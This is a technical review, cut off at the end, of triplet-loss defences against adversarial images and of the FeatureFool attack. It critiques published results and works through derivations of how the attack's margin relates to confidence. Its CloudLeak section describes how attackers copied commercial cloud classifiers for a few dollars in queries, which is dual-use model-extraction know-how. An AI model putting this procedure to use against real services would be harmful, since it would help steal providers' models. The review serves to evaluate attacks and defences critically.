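Adversarial training, a common defence, uses the network's current weights to make adversarial versions of the training images, trains the network to label them correctly, and repeats this as the weights change. Plain adversarial training doesn't directly control where the features of those images lie. *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization* (Zhong and Deng, 2019) and *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) added a triplet loss to do this, as did Li and colleagues (2019). All three methods use the adversarial image as the anchor but differ in how they make it and what they compare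 it with.

| Method | Anchor | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and Deng | Feature adversary | Its unchanged source | Its guide image |
| Mao and colleagues | Label adversary | Another image of the same class | Nearest image of another class in a sample |
| Li and colleagues | Label adversary | Its unchanged source | An image of another class |

The scores below date from 2019 and were measured with the attacks of that time. Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on a network's robustness, because a better attack can lower it.

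### Training against feature adversaries

Zhong and Deng's method sets the attack and the training directly against each other. The program first makes a feature adversary from a source image and a guide of another class. It then adds this term to the training loss:

max(0, ‖E(x') − E(x_s)‖² − ‖E(x') − E(x_g)‖² + M)

E(x) is the vector of features just before the classification layer, scaled to length one. The attack changes an image's pixels to bring its features closer to those of the guide. Training adjusts the network's weights to move these features away from the guide's again and back towards those of the source image.

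The margin also affects unattacked images. If the attack had no effect, x' would have the source's features, and the loss would be zero only if the squared distance between source and guide was at least M. The largest margin used on faces, 1.4, therefore requires an angle of at least about 73 degrees between the features of two different people, and the smallest, 0.2, at least about 26 degrees.

On MNIST, most of the triplet method's large gain over plain adversarial training comes from a weak comparison. Zhong and Deng tested ResNet-18 with changes of up to 30% of the pixel range. Under an iterative label attack, accuracy was 3.1% with plain adversarial training and 98.7% with the triplet method. However, their plain version trained only on images from the single-step fast gradient sign method. Mao and colleagues trained a different network on images from a 40-step attack, and their plain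 version kept 95.95% accuracy under the same type of iterative attack with the same limit.

The triplet method's MNIST scores are also suspicious. The single-step attack reduced accuracy to 96.8%, slightly lower than the iterative attack did. The iterative attack had enough steps to reach the same limit, so a well-guided search should have done at least as much damage. The network's gradients may have guided the search poorly, in which case a different attack might have found more errors.

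The face recognition test was fairer because Zhong and Deng trained the plain version on feature adversaries too. They altered 13,233 photographs to pass for each of five people. A feature attack succeeded if the distance to the intended person fell below a threshold that accepted one in 1,000 pairs of different people. A label attack succeeded if the network's classification layer gave the altered photograph the same identity as the intended person. The table gives success rates for iterative attacks with a limit of 10 levels.

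| Training photographs | Attack | No defence | Plain adversarial training | Triplet method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | Features | 100% | 49.5% | 27.4% |
| CASIA-WebFace | Label | 98.3% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| VGGFace2 | Features | 100% | 63.8% | 35.6% |
| VGGFace2 | Label | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MS1M | Features | 100% | 62.6% | 61.4% |
| MS1M | Label | 69.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Plain adversarial training stopped almost all the label attacks, but about half or more of the feature attacks still succeeded. The two kinds of attack have different criteria for success, so the rates are not strictly comparable. Still, a defence that does well against label attacks may leave a matching system badly exposed to feature attacks.

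The triplet method nearly halved the success rate of feature attacks on two of the training sets but hardly changed it on MS1M, which has many more people than the others. Zhong and Deng then fine-tuned the MS1M network on VGGFace2 with the triplet method, which reduced the attack success rate to 19.5%. The benefit also depended on the strength of the attack. With a limit of 5 levels on VGGFace2, attacks succeeded slightly more often against the triplet method than against plain training, at 6.1% and 5.5%. Recognition accuracy on unchanged photographs stayed within about one percentage point of that of the undefended networks.

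The attack targeted the same features that the defence protects, so it is a more relevant test for matching systems than a label attack. But it ran for only about a dozen steps and used the same kind of search as in training, so a longer or different search could succeed more often.

### Choosing the nearest wrong image

Mao and colleagues made their adversarial images with an ordinary label attack and applied the triplet loss to the features before the classification layer. They measured distance by angle, with margins of 0.01 to 0.05. They argued that a random image of another class is usually too far from the adversarial image to be a useful negative, because the triplet already satisfies the margin. Instead, they drew a sample of images and used the nearest one from a wrong class.

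They tested the networks with an attack that searches from 20 random points around each image and succeeds if any search finds an error. The table gives accuracy on unchanged images and under this attack. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset | Training | Unchanged images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Plain adversarial | 99.24% | 93.87% |
| MNIST | With triplets | 99.52% | 96.79% |
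| CIFAR-10 | Plain adversarial | 87.14% | 45.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | With triplets | 86.21% | 50.03% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Plain adversarial | 44.77% | 19.25% |
| Tiny ImageNet | With triplets | 40.89% | 20.47% |

The gain on CIFAR-10 was nearly five points, but the network still misclassified half the images after changes of at most 8 levels. On Tiny ImageNet, the triplets raised accuracy under attack by 1.2 points and lowered it on unchanged images by 3.9.

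The choice of negative explains most of the CIFAR-10 gain. With random negatives, accuracy under the same attack was 45.55%, hardly better than with plain adversarial training. Robustness was generally best when the program chose the negative from a pool of 500 to 1,000 images. It was slightly worse with a pool of 2,000, which makes the nearest negatives harder. The hardest negatives had also caused problems in training FaceNet.

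These tests are more convincing than the MNIST results of Zhong and Deng. The attacks had full access to the defended network and used many random starts. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 70.63% on adversarial images from another network, higher than under the direct attack, as one would expect if the defended network's gradients are informative. Mao and colleagues also plotted the loss around a few images and found it slightly smoother than with the other methods.

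However, they report no attack aimed at the features trained with the triplet loss. They did classify adversarial images by a vote among the 50 nearest neighbours in feature space. On CIFAR-10, the vote was right for 51.74% of these images, compared with 47.46% after plain adversarial training. This gives some support for using the triplet loss in image search, but an attacker who targets the distances directly could do more damage, as the face results suggest.

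### Mixing attacks during training

Li and colleagues compared each adversarial image with its original and with an image of another class. They measured distance as the largest difference in any single output of the last layer. In an extended version of the method, they made training images with several attacks on several networks.

The benefit depended heavily on which attacks they used in training. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 after ten rounds, so lower is better. "Gradient-based" covers the fast gradient sign method and three related attacks. C&W is the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

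| Attacks used in training | Attack in the test | Plain adversarial training | With triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Fast gradient sign | 50% | 42% |
| Gradient-based | C&W | 99% | 98% |
| Gradient-based and C&W | Fast gradient sign | 64% | 44% |
| Gradient-based and C&W | C&W | 61% | 44% |

The triplet term gave almost no protection against C&W unless the network had been trained on such images. With that training, the term removed more than a quarter of the errors, but error rates remained high, even for a single-step attack.

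It is also unclear how demanding these tests were. Li and colleagues call them white-box but elsewhere describe the test images as transferred from known models, so the attacks may not have used the gradients of the final, defended network.

They also added the triplet term to three existing defences that make gradients hard to use, for example by encoding the input or transforming it at random. With one such encoding on CIFAR-10, the term reduced the error rate under an iterative attack from 20.9% to 13.4%. Li and colleagues note that other researchers had already broken defences of this kind with attacks designed to get around them, but did not test against those attacks. The lower error rates are therefore weak evidence of robustness.

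### Defending a ranking

Zhou and colleagues tried to train ranking networks on strong adversarial images in the usual way, but the training loss diverged. They turned to a simpler kind of adversarial image, changed so that its features move as far as possible from where they started, in any direction. They reasoned that every ranking attack has to move the features a long way, so a network that resists large movements should resist every ranking attack. They changed all three images of each ordinary triplet in this way and trained on the result.

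On Stanford Online Products, the defence gave moderate protection against small changes. With a pixel limit of 1%, the attack raised a random product to 7.5%, compared with 0.0% without the defence, and lowered a top product to 66.4%, compared with 99.7%. With a limit of 6%, it raised a random product to 0.1% and lowered a top product to 97.3%, so little protection remained. The defence also reduced the share of ordinary queries with a correct first result from 63.1% to 46.4%.

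The defence worked better on MNIST. Even with a limit of 30%, the attack raised a random digit's rank only to 30.7%, compared with 2.1% without the defence, and the share of correct first results fell by less than one percentage point. Zhou and colleagues suspected that real systems would be easier to attack than their small test networks, because companies usually train such systems on larger and more difficult datasets.

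These attacks used the defended network's gradients and directly targeted the ranking, which the defence was meant to protect. They also showed that limiting how far features can move does not by itself protect the ranking. On MNIST, the defence cut the largest possible movement to nearly zero, yet the attacks could still change the order. If a network places many images close together, even a very small movement can change their order.

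A follow-up, *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021), proposed training the network to stop attacks from pulling the positive and negative images towards each other. This "anti-collapse" triplet focuses on the distance between images that should stay apart, rather than on how far each image moves from its starting point. The follow-up extended the tests to photographs of birds and cars and scored each network against a set of attacks. It reports a significant improvement in robustness, whereas Zhou and colleagues had described theirs as moderate.

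## FeatureFool and what its margin controls

In Zhong and Deng's defence, training changed the model's weights to pull the features of a feature adversary back towards its source image and away from its guide. FeatureFool instead changes the image's pixels to move its features towards the guide and away from the source. Yu, Yang and colleagues designed it in *CloudLeak* (2020) to make images close to a decision boundary, which they sent as queries to commercial classifiers. They expected the victim's answers to be most informative there, although *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (2023) reported mixed results for such queries. The attacker runs FeatureFool on the substitute model, so making the images takes no queries to the victim.

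The method solves this problem for the changed image x':

minimise d(x', x_s) + λ · max(D(φ_k(x'), φ_k(x_g)) − D(φ_k(x'), φ_k(x_s)) + M, 0)

subject to x' ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The first term, d, measures how much the pixels have changed. The second is a triplet loss with the changed image as the anchor, the guide as the positive and the source as the negative. The weight λ sets how much the triplet loss counts relative to the pixel change.

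### The three steps

The program first runs the source, the guide and the changed image through the network and records their features at one layer. The features of the source and guide stay fixed, but the program must recompute those of the changed image whenever its pixels change. Yu and colleagues do not say which layer they used. Their diagram labels the features Z, which is also their symbol for the logits, so even the type of layer is uncertain.

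The second step computes a salience map, which scores the features by their influence on the class and picks the ones to change. Yu and colleagues say this distinguishes their attack from earlier feature attacks, which only copy the guide's features. In their conference talk, they list the combination of salience map and features among their conclusions. However, they give no formula for the map, and the objective above does not depend on it.

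An older attack that scores pixels suggests how such a map might work. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which considers pixels in pairs. For each pair, the attack sums the gradients of the target class's logit to get α and the gradients of all the other logits to get β. Among pairs with positive α and negative β, it changes the one with the largest −αβ. A pair with α = 3 and β = −2 scores 6 and beats one with α = 5 and β = −0.5, which scores 2.5. A pair with α = 4 and β = 1 is excluded because changing it would also raise the other classes' combined logits. Applied to features, the same rule would select those that favour the guide's class over the rest, and the distances in the triplet loss might then count only those features. This is a guess, since the FeatureFool paper doesn't describe the step in enough detail to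 reproduce it.

The third step is the search, which uses L-BFGS with bounds, the same solver as the feature adversaries of 2016. Yu and colleagues start from the older problem of finding the smallest change that gives the image a chosen label l. The condition f(x') = l is hard for a solver because the label stays the same over most small changes and then switches abruptly. They replace this condition with the triplet loss, which changes gradually as the features move. This assumes that two images with similar inner features usually get the same label.

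The bounds are looser here than in 2016 because they only keep pixels within the valid range from 0 to 1, not close to their values in the source. Only the penalty d discourages large changes. Yu and colleagues mention a budget η for the size of the change, but it doesn't appear in their formula. They also claim that the triplet loss converges faster and produces better attacks than several alternatives, including L2 loss, but they report no measurements to support this.

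### Where the search stops

The loss in plain feature matching reaches zero only when the changed image has exactly the guide's features, so it provides no earlier stopping point. Sabour and colleagues let the search continue until it could get no closer within the pixel limit, up to 500 iterations in one of their tests. Their images usually ended up very close to the guide in features, regardless of where the decision boundary lay. Other researchers ended the search early by checking the label or identity after each step, but that check was separate from the loss.

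The triplet loss falls to zero once the changed image is closer to the guide than to the source by at least M. Beyond that point, only the pixel penalty has any effect, and it pulls the image back toward the source. If λ is large enough, the solver therefore settles where the triplet loss just reaches zero.

Yu and colleagues do not work out where this edge lies. The following derivation is not from their paper. Suppose the features of the source and guide are 10 apart, and the changed image's features lie on the straight line between them, at a distance t from the source. With plain, unsquared distances, the loss is

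max((10 − t) − t + M, 0) = max(10 + M − 2t, 0)

It reaches zero at t = (10 + M)/2.

| M | Distance from the source at which the loss reaches zero |
|---|---|
| −5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 10, at the guide itself |
| Above 10 | Never |

No image can satisfy a margin M above 10, because the source and guide are 10 apart. By the triangle inequality, an image's distance to the source can exceed its distance to the guide by at most that much. If M is −10 or less, the loss is already zero at the source, so the solver doesn't need to change the image.

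Away from the line, the edge is the set of points that are exactly M closer to the guide than to the source. For M = 0, this is the flat surface halfway between the two. For M between 0 and 10, it is one branch of a hyperbola, or its equivalent in more dimensions, which curves around the guide and narrows as M grows.

Squared distances, which FaceNet used, give a different shape. Let the source be at (0, 0) and the guide at (10, 0), and call the changed image's features (u, v). Then

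(u − 10)² + v² − u² − v² + M = 100 − 20u + M

The v terms cancel, so the loss reaches zero at u = (100 + M)/20. The edge is now a plane at right angles to the line from source to guide. It crosses the line at 5 for M = 0, at 6 for M = 20 and at 8 for M = 60. A margin above 100 puts the plane beyond the guide, where an image could in principle still reach it. The triplet loss also pushes the features in the same direction everywhere, parallel to that line, whereas plain feature matching pushes them directly towards the guide.

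Yu and colleagues do not say whether they square the distances. They use an unsquared norm both to define D for plain feature matching and in their formula for M, so unsquared distances seem more likely.

### When M has no effect

M is a constant added to the difference of distances, so it doesn't change the gradient while the loss is positive and only determines where the loss reaches zero. Whether M affects the final image therefore depends on λ.

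Suppose that moving the features a distance t along the line requires a pixel distance of 0.1t². With plain distances, the solver minimises 0.1t² + λ(10 + M − 2t) until the triplet loss reaches zero. The minimum of this expression is at t = 10λ, which doesn't depend on M. With λ = 0.3, the search ends 3 from the source whether M is 0, 5 or 8. With M = 5, the triplet loss reaches zero at t = 7.5. The search gets there only if λ is at least 0.75, and raising λ above that doesn't move the image any further.

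The usual rule for choosing such a weight comes from the Carlini-Wagner attack. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* recommends the smallest weight at which the search brings the loss down to zero. In a test on one loss function, the attack rarely succeeded with weights below 0.1. It always succeeded with weights above 1, but made larger changes than necessary.

Yu and colleagues give almost the opposite rule. They recommend the smallest λ that keeps the triplet loss above zero, which they say makes the most of the perturbation budget in feature space. Taken literally, this doesn't work, because λ = 0 leaves the image unchanged and the loss is still above zero for any M above −10 in the example. They may have meant the Carlini-Wagner rule, since their reason for choosing λ carefully, to minimise both terms at the same time, is nearly the same as the one given for that attack.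 If the loss did stay above zero, M would not affect the image for a given λ.

### How the Carlini-Wagner margin works

The Carlini-Wagner attack also minimises the pixel change plus a weighted loss, but its loss uses logits instead of feature distances. For a target class t it is

max(max over i ≠ t of Z_i(x') − Z_t(x'), −κ)

Here Z_i is the logit for class i. The loss stops falling once the target's logit is κ higher than every other. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) moves κ inside the maximum:

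max(max over i ≠ t of Z_i(x') − Z_t(x') + κ, 0)

The two versions differ only by the constant κ, so they lead to the same image. The second has the same form as the triplet loss, with κ in place of M and a difference of logits in place of a difference of distances.

Larger values of κ require a more confident misclassification. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), images made with κ = 0 are only just classified as the target class. Wiyatno and colleagues add that a slight further change can undo the misclassification. For two classes, a logit lead of κ gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−κ)), or about 95% for κ = 3.

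With more classes, κ only sets limits on the confidence. If the target leads the runner-up by exactly κ and there are m classes, the confidence is at least

1 / (1 + (m − 1)e^(−κ))

The confidence reaches this minimum when all the other classes tie for second place. With κ = 3 and the 43 classes of the traffic sign dataset that Yu and colleagues used, the minimum is about 32%. The maximum is still about 95%, which the confidence approaches when only one other class has a non-negligible probability. So even κ doesn't fix the confidence exactly, but it guarantees the label on the attacker's model.

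*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* also tested how κ affects transfer. With two networks trained on separate halves of a set of handwritten digits, the share of images that fooled the second network rose steadily as κ increased from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. Transfer to a network protected by defensive distillation reached 100% only at κ = 40. A small κ is sure to keep an image near the boundary of the network used to make it, but not necessarily near the boundary of another network.

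An attack in *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness* (2018) falls between the two methods. The paper studied networks that represent each class by a fixed vector. The attack's loss is the distance between the network's output and the target class's vector, minus the distance to the nearest other class's vector, cut off at zero. The loss has no margin, and it is zero only when the network predicts the target class, because the network chooses the class by comparing these distances. FeatureFool uses distances to two individual images, which the classifier doesn't use to choose a label, so an image can be closer to the guide than to the source and still have the source's label.

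### Whether M controls confidence

Yu and colleagues claim that M controls the confidence of the misclassification in the same way as κ, so both methods can make images close to the boundary. Jin, Yu and Ho, in a talk also titled *CloudLeak*, describe the aim as a low confidence score for the true class and likewise say that M controls it. The paper instead describes the aim as low confidence for the target class. With only two classes, the two confidences add to 100%, so the attack can't push both below 50%. An image on the boundary, at 50% for each class, comes closest to meeting both aims.

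The analysis below is again not from the paper. If the features come from the layer just before the logits, the guide class leads the source class by

(w_g − w_s) · φ(x') + b_g − b_s

where w and b are the weights and biases for the two classes. With squared distances, the difference inside the triplet loss is

−2(φ(x_g) − φ(x_s)) · φ(x') + ‖φ(x_g)‖² − ‖φ(x_s)‖²

Both expressions are linear in the changed image's features, but they measure progress in different directions. The Carlini-Wagner loss uses a direction set by the classifier's weights, while the triplet loss uses the line from the source to the guide, which depends on those two images and not on the classifier's last layer. M therefore controls confidence only if the two directions line up.

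A two-class example shows how much this matters. The source stays at (0, 0) and the guide at (10, 0), distances are squared, and the gap between the two logits is u − 5, so the classifier's direction matches the source-guide line. With M = 20, the edge is at u = 6, where the gap is 1 and the confidence in the guide's class is 73%. Raising M to 60 moves the edge to u = 8, where the gap is 3 and the confidence is 95%. In this case, a larger M gives higher confidence, as Yu and colleagues claim.

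If the gap is instead 0.6u + 0.8v − 3, the classifier still labels the source and guide correctly, each with about 95% confidence, but its direction is tilted by 53 degrees.

| Logit gap | Features of the changed image | Margin met | Confidence in the guide's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| u − 5 | (6, 0) | 20 | 73% |
| u − 5 | (8, 0) | 60 | 95% |
| 0.6u + 0.8v − 3 | (8, 0) | 60 | 86% |
| 0.6u + 0.8v − 3 | (8, −3) | 60 | 35% |

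The last two images satisfy the same margin exactly. For (8, −3), the squared distances are 73 to the source and 13 to the guide, a difference of 60. Yet the image still has the source's label at 35% confidence, so meeting the margin did not cause a misclassification.

A solver could easily end at a point like (8, −3), because the pixel penalty favours the smallest pixel change that reaches the edge, and that change need not move the features along the source-guide line. If the network is close to linear near the source, with Jacobian A, the smallest L2 pixel change that reaches the edge moves the features in the direction AAᵀ(φ(x_g) − φ(x_s)), which generally differs from φ(x_g) − φ(x_s). If the smallest pixel change that raises the first feature by 8 also lowers the second by 3, the solver will end at (8, −3).

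Plain distances reduce the problem because the edge of the region that meets the margin curves around the guide. With M = 6, the points (8, 0) and (8.75, −3) both lie on the edge, and the tilted classifier's confidence in the guide's label is 86% at the first and 46% at the second. With M = 8, this classifier gives the guide's label to every point that meets the margin, though its confidence may be barely above 50%. A more strongly tilted classifier would need a larger margin to guarantee even the label.

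Even with the directions aligned, the same M can give different confidences for different image pairs. Suppose the source and guide are L apart in feature space and the logit gap is u − L/2, so the boundary lies halfway between them. With squared distances, the edge is M/(2L) past the boundary. For M = 20, the confidence is 88% when L is 5, 73% when L is 10 and 62% when L is 20. With plain distances, the edge on the line is M/2 past the halfway point if M is at most L, which would make the confidence more consistent. But real classifiers don't place every boundary halfway between the source and guide, and the logits don't change at the same rate for every pair of classes.

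The salience map could help here, if it works as guessed above. Suppose the guide is at (6, 8) and the logit gap is u − 3, so the second feature has no influence on the label. With squared distances over both features and M = 20, the points (10, 0) and (2, 6) both lie on the edge, but confidence is over 99% at the first and 27% at the second. If the map removes the second feature from the distances, the edge depends only on u, and with a margin of 12 every point on it has 73% confidence. A map that selects the features that matter to the classifier would bring the two directions closer together. The paper gives no formula for the map, so it's impossible to tell how much of this benefit the real method has.

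Yu and colleagues report no measurements of confidence at different values of M. The talk shows one example with faces, where the source is classified as neutral with a score of 0.99 and the guide as happy with 0.98. The changed image apparently has a score of 0.01 for happy, marked as wrong. If these scores are probabilities over the seven emotions in their experiments, 0.01 can't be the confidence in the predicted label, because the highest of seven probabilities must be at least 0.14. The example therefore doesn't clearly support the claim about M.

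It's also unclear why the attacker would need M to control confidence on the substitute, since the attacker has the substitute's weights and can compute its confidence for any image directly. Extraction depends on how close the image lies to the victim's boundary, but M sets a distance only in the substitute's features.

Yu and colleagues also describe the size of FeatureFool's changes inconsistently. In the talk, they say the method was meant to reduce the perturbation and produce more robust adversarial examples. In the paper, they list larger perturbations as a limitation of both FeatureFool and plain feature matching, because heavily changed images can spoil the substitute's training data. They report no perturbation sizes that would resolve the inconsistency. Robustness also conflicts with the aim of staying near the boundary, where a slight change can switch the label back.

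### Two definitions of M

In the description of the method, Yu and colleagues set M by a formula:

M = 0.5 − (the mean feature distance between two images of the source's class)

M is 0.5 minus the mean L2 distance over all pairs of input images in that class. If three images are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 apart, the mean is 0.3 and M is 0.2. If they are 6, 8 and 10 apart, the mean is 8 and M is −7.5.

A negative margin lets the search stop while the changed image is still closer to the source than to the guide. With plain distances and a guide 10 away from the source, M = −7.5 stops the search only 1.25 from the source. The classifier with the gap u − 5 would still give that image the source's label, with about 98% confidence. If the mean distance within the class were 10.5 or more, the image wouldn't change at all.

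The formula gives a positive M only when images of the same class are less than 0.5 apart on average. Even if every feature vector has length one, as in FaceNet, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of only about 29 degrees. Yu and colleagues don't say whether they scaled the features. They report that the adversarial images always fooled the substitute, which would be surprising if the margins were strongly negative. Perhaps they scaled the features so that distances were small, or used values of M other than those the formula gives.

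The formula is also hard to justify. It gives a smaller margin to a class whose images are widely spread, although one would expect an image to have to move further to leave such a class. Yu and colleagues explain only that they chose the definition for simplicity and set the constant of 0.5 by experiment.

The paper defines M differently in a test of whether a detector would notice the queries. There, M is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.8 times the feature distance between the source image and the changed image, so it is always positive. This definition is circular if taken literally, because the solver needs M to find the changed image, and M depends on that image.

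One way to make sense of it is to recompute M at every step. If M is a fraction m of the current distance to the source, the loss reaches zero when

D(φ(x'), φ(x_g)) ≤ (1 − m) · D(φ(x'), φ(x_s))

If the source and guide are 10 apart, this happens on the line between them at 10/(2 − m) from the source, or about 5.3, 6.7 and 8.3 for the three fractions. The classifier with the gap u − 5 would give these points confidences of about 57%, 84% and 97%. The largest fraction therefore moves the image well past the boundary, although the method was meant to keep it close.

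Under this reading, the region where the loss is zero is a ball that contains the guide, and a larger fraction shrinks the ball. For m = 0.8, the tilted classifier gives every point in the ball at least 76% confidence in the guide's class. For m = 0.5, the lowest confidence is about 16%, so many points could still have the source's label. The alternative is to run the attack once, measure the distance and keep M fixed in a second run, which makes the region's boundary a hyperbola again. Yu and colleagues don't say which they did, or report the values of M that their formula produced in the extraction experiments.

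## CloudLeak: training copies of commercial classifiers on FeatureFool images

Yu and colleagues used FeatureFool images to copy classifiers hosted by Microsoft, Google, IBM, Face++ and Clarifai. On the four main tasks, the copies came within three percentage points of the victims' accuracy after 1,500 to 2,550 queries, at a cost of $1.00 to $7.65 per victim. It's less clear how much of this success came from FeatureFool, because the attack also relied on pre-trained networks and on images suited to each task.

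### The extraction loop

The attacker builds a substitute model by taking a published network, such as VGG19 or ResNet50, and giving it a new output layer for the victim's classes. In each round, the attacker uses the current substitute to alter a new batch of images related to the victim's task, then sends the altered images to the victim. The attacker then retrains the substitute's last few layers on the victim's outputs, keeping the earlier convolutional layers frozen so that there are far fewer weights to learn.

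Yu and colleagues leave parts of this loop unclear. They describe a selection step that keeps only the images with the lowest confidence, but their formula for it uses the victim's weights, which the attacker doesn't have. Their printed algorithm omits this step and sends every altered image to the victim. They also don't report the number of rounds or say whether they trained on the victim's labels alone or also on its confidence scores.

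CloudLeak compared five kinds of query. The first was random images, which are unaltered pictures from the task's domain. The other four were images altered by different methods: projected gradient descent (PGD, an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method), the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), plain feature matching (feature adversaries, FA) and FeatureFool (FF).

Yu and colleagues trained four of the six victim models themselves by uploading public datasets to commercial services. They trained a traffic sign classifier and a flower classifier on Microsoft's service, another flower classifier on Google's, and a face recognition model on IBM's. The other two were the providers' own models: an emotion classifier from Face++ and a Clarifai filter for images unsuitable for work.

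### The attacks used for comparison

Yu and colleagues also compared CloudLeak with three earlier extraction attacks, which had different aims and had mostly dealt with different kinds of victim.

Tramèr and colleagues had tested several ways to copy a model that returns only a label. The simplest was to train on random inputs. Another used line searches, which narrow the gap between two inputs with different labels until they find a point close to the victim's boundary. The method most like CloudLeak's loop was adaptive retraining, in which the attacker sends the inputs its current substitute is least certain about. On two-class linear models, line searches and adaptive retraining both clearly beat random inputs, and adaptive retraining reached over 99% agreement with 827 queries on average. On neural networks, the two methods gave little benefit over random inputs. Reaching about 99% agreement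 took 108,200 queries per network on average, or 100 per parameter. These networks had only about 1,080 parameters each, compared with many millions in VGG19.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, wanted a substitute on which to make adversarial images for the victim. They began with a small set of images and doubled it each round by adding a changed copy of every image:

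x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F_c(x))

Here c is the label the victim gave to x, F_c is the substitute's output for that label, and λ is the step size. As written, the step raises F_c, so it may move the image away from the boundary. The researchers found that periodically reversing the sign of the step improved the substitute.

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on a digit classifier they had trained through an online service, which reported its accuracy as 94.97%. Starting from 100 digits drawn by hand, six doublings produced 6,400 images and a substitute with 67.00% accuracy. Starting from 150 images in the standard test set, the substitute reached 81.20%, and the victim misclassified up to 84.24% of the adversarial images made with it. The CloudLeak comparison ranks this attack by substitute accuracy, but Papernot and colleagues state that they did not design the method to maximise it. On traffic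 signs, adversarial images from a substitute with 60.12% accuracy fooled the victim about as often as, or more often than, those from substitutes with 71.42%.

The third attack uses unaltered images. In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) sent the victim about 3.4 million ordinary photographs, mostly unrelated to its task, and fine-tuned a pre-trained VGG-16 on the labels it returned. On three tasks, the copies reached 93.7% to 99.2% of the victim's accuracy. The researchers also copied Microsoft's emotion classifier, which was only 35.1% accurate on their test images. A copy trained on unrelated photographs was 34.1% accurate, and one trained on 65,660 pictures of faces was 35.4% accurate.

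Labelling those 65,660 pictures for the Copycat attack cost $6.57. In their summary of earlier work, Yu and colleagues rate the cost of Copycat as "High" and that of their own attack as "Low", although they spent $7.65 to copy a flower classifier. Copycat used many more queries, but the service it queried charged much less for each one.

### How the five kinds of query performed

The table gives the percentage of test images that each substitute classified correctly at the largest query budget.

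| Task | Queries | Random | PGD | FA | CW | FF | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (Microsoft) | 2,150 | 70.03 | 72.20 | 71.30 | 74.94 | 76.05 | 77.93 |
| Flowers (Microsoft) | 2,550 | 79.22 | 83.24 | 84.12 | 89.20 | 88.14 | 90.69 |
| Content filter (Clarifai) | 1,500 | 76.10 | 78.50 | 80.20 | 89.70 | 91.60 | 92.10 |
| Emotions (Face++) | 2,000 | 58.10 | 62.00 | 64.10 | 71.19 | 70.76 | 72.10 |

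Substitutes trained on random images alone reached 81% to 90% of the victim's accuracy, so most of the saving over earlier attacks probably comes from the pre-trained network and relevant images, which were used in every column. Of the networks tested, AlexNet, the oldest and simplest, gave the worst copies. VGGFace, which was trained on faces, gave the best copies of the emotion classifier.

Over random images, plain feature matching gained only 1.3 to 6.0 points and PGD 2.2 to 4.0, while FeatureFool gained 6.0 to 15.5 and CW 4.9 to 13.6. CW works on the logits and did about as well as FeatureFool, so FeatureFool's advantage can't come simply from using features.

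Yu and colleagues attribute the success of CW and FeatureFool to their confidence settings, κ and M, which they say keep the images close to the boundary. The results are consistent with this, because PGD and plain feature matching have no such stopping point and can push an image far into the wrong class. But CW and FeatureFool also penalise the size of the pixel change, so their images may have stayed more like the ordinary photographs in the test set. That would make them better training data regardless of their distance from the boundary. The two explanations are hard to separate without measurements of either the pixel changes or the distance to the boundary.

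FeatureFool beat CW in nine of the twelve combinations of task and budget, including all four tasks at the smallest budget. CW was ahead on emotions at the two larger budgets and on flowers at the largest. Some of these differences are small. At the largest budget, CW's lead was about four images out of 1,010 on emotions and about 11 out of 1,020 on flowers. At 89% accuracy on 1,020 images, the standard error from the choice of test images alone is about one percentage point. In a later talk, Yu and colleagues claimed only that FeatureFool needed fewer queries than the other methods "in most cases".

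The next table shows how many points FeatureFool gained over random images at each budget.

| Task | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 5.8 | 21.6 | 6.0 |
| Flowers | 5.6 | 8.3 | 8.9 |
| Content filter | 11.1 | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| Emotions | 17.9 | 22.2 | 12.7 |

Yu and colleagues say that the advantage of adversarial images shrinks as the number of queries grows. Between the middle and largest query budgets, FeatureFool's advantage shrank on traffic signs and emotions but kept growing on flowers and the content filter.

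FeatureFool needed fewer queries than random images to reach the same accuracy. If accuracy rose linearly between the reported query budgets, it took about 1,580 queries to match 2,150 random images on traffic signs and about 1,970 to match 2,550 on flowers, roughly a quarter fewer on both tasks. On emotions it needed over 40% fewer, and on the content filter 500 FeatureFool queries did as well as 1,500 random ones. These reductions are useful, but much smaller than the difference between CloudLeak's roughly 3,000 queries and the 66,000 or more that Yu and colleagues list for some earlier attacks.

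### How the earlier attacks did on the same victims

When Yu and colleagues ran the line-search attack on the traffic sign classifier, the attack reached 15.97% accuracy with 2,150 queries and 25.17% with 5,000. Random images had reached 70.03% with 2,150, so the line-search attack is a weak baseline. Yu and colleagues suggest that line searches produce many nearly identical images. If their searches also started from random pixel values, the images would have looked like noise, and Papernot and colleagues had already found that substitutes failed to learn from noise images.

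The Copycat attack reached roughly 45% on flowers with 1,530 queries, about 28 points behind FeatureFool. Random images reached 64.02% with the same number of queries. Both sets of images were unaltered, so alteration can't explain the difference between the two. Copycat's use of irrelevant pictures may explain it, since Yu and colleagues found that such pictures tend to get noisy labels. The original Copycat attack made up for irrelevant pictures by using millions of them.

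Papernot and colleagues' method came closer, reaching 81.76% on flowers with 2,550 queries, 2.5 points above random images and 6.4 points below FeatureFool.

### Why queries near the boundary might help

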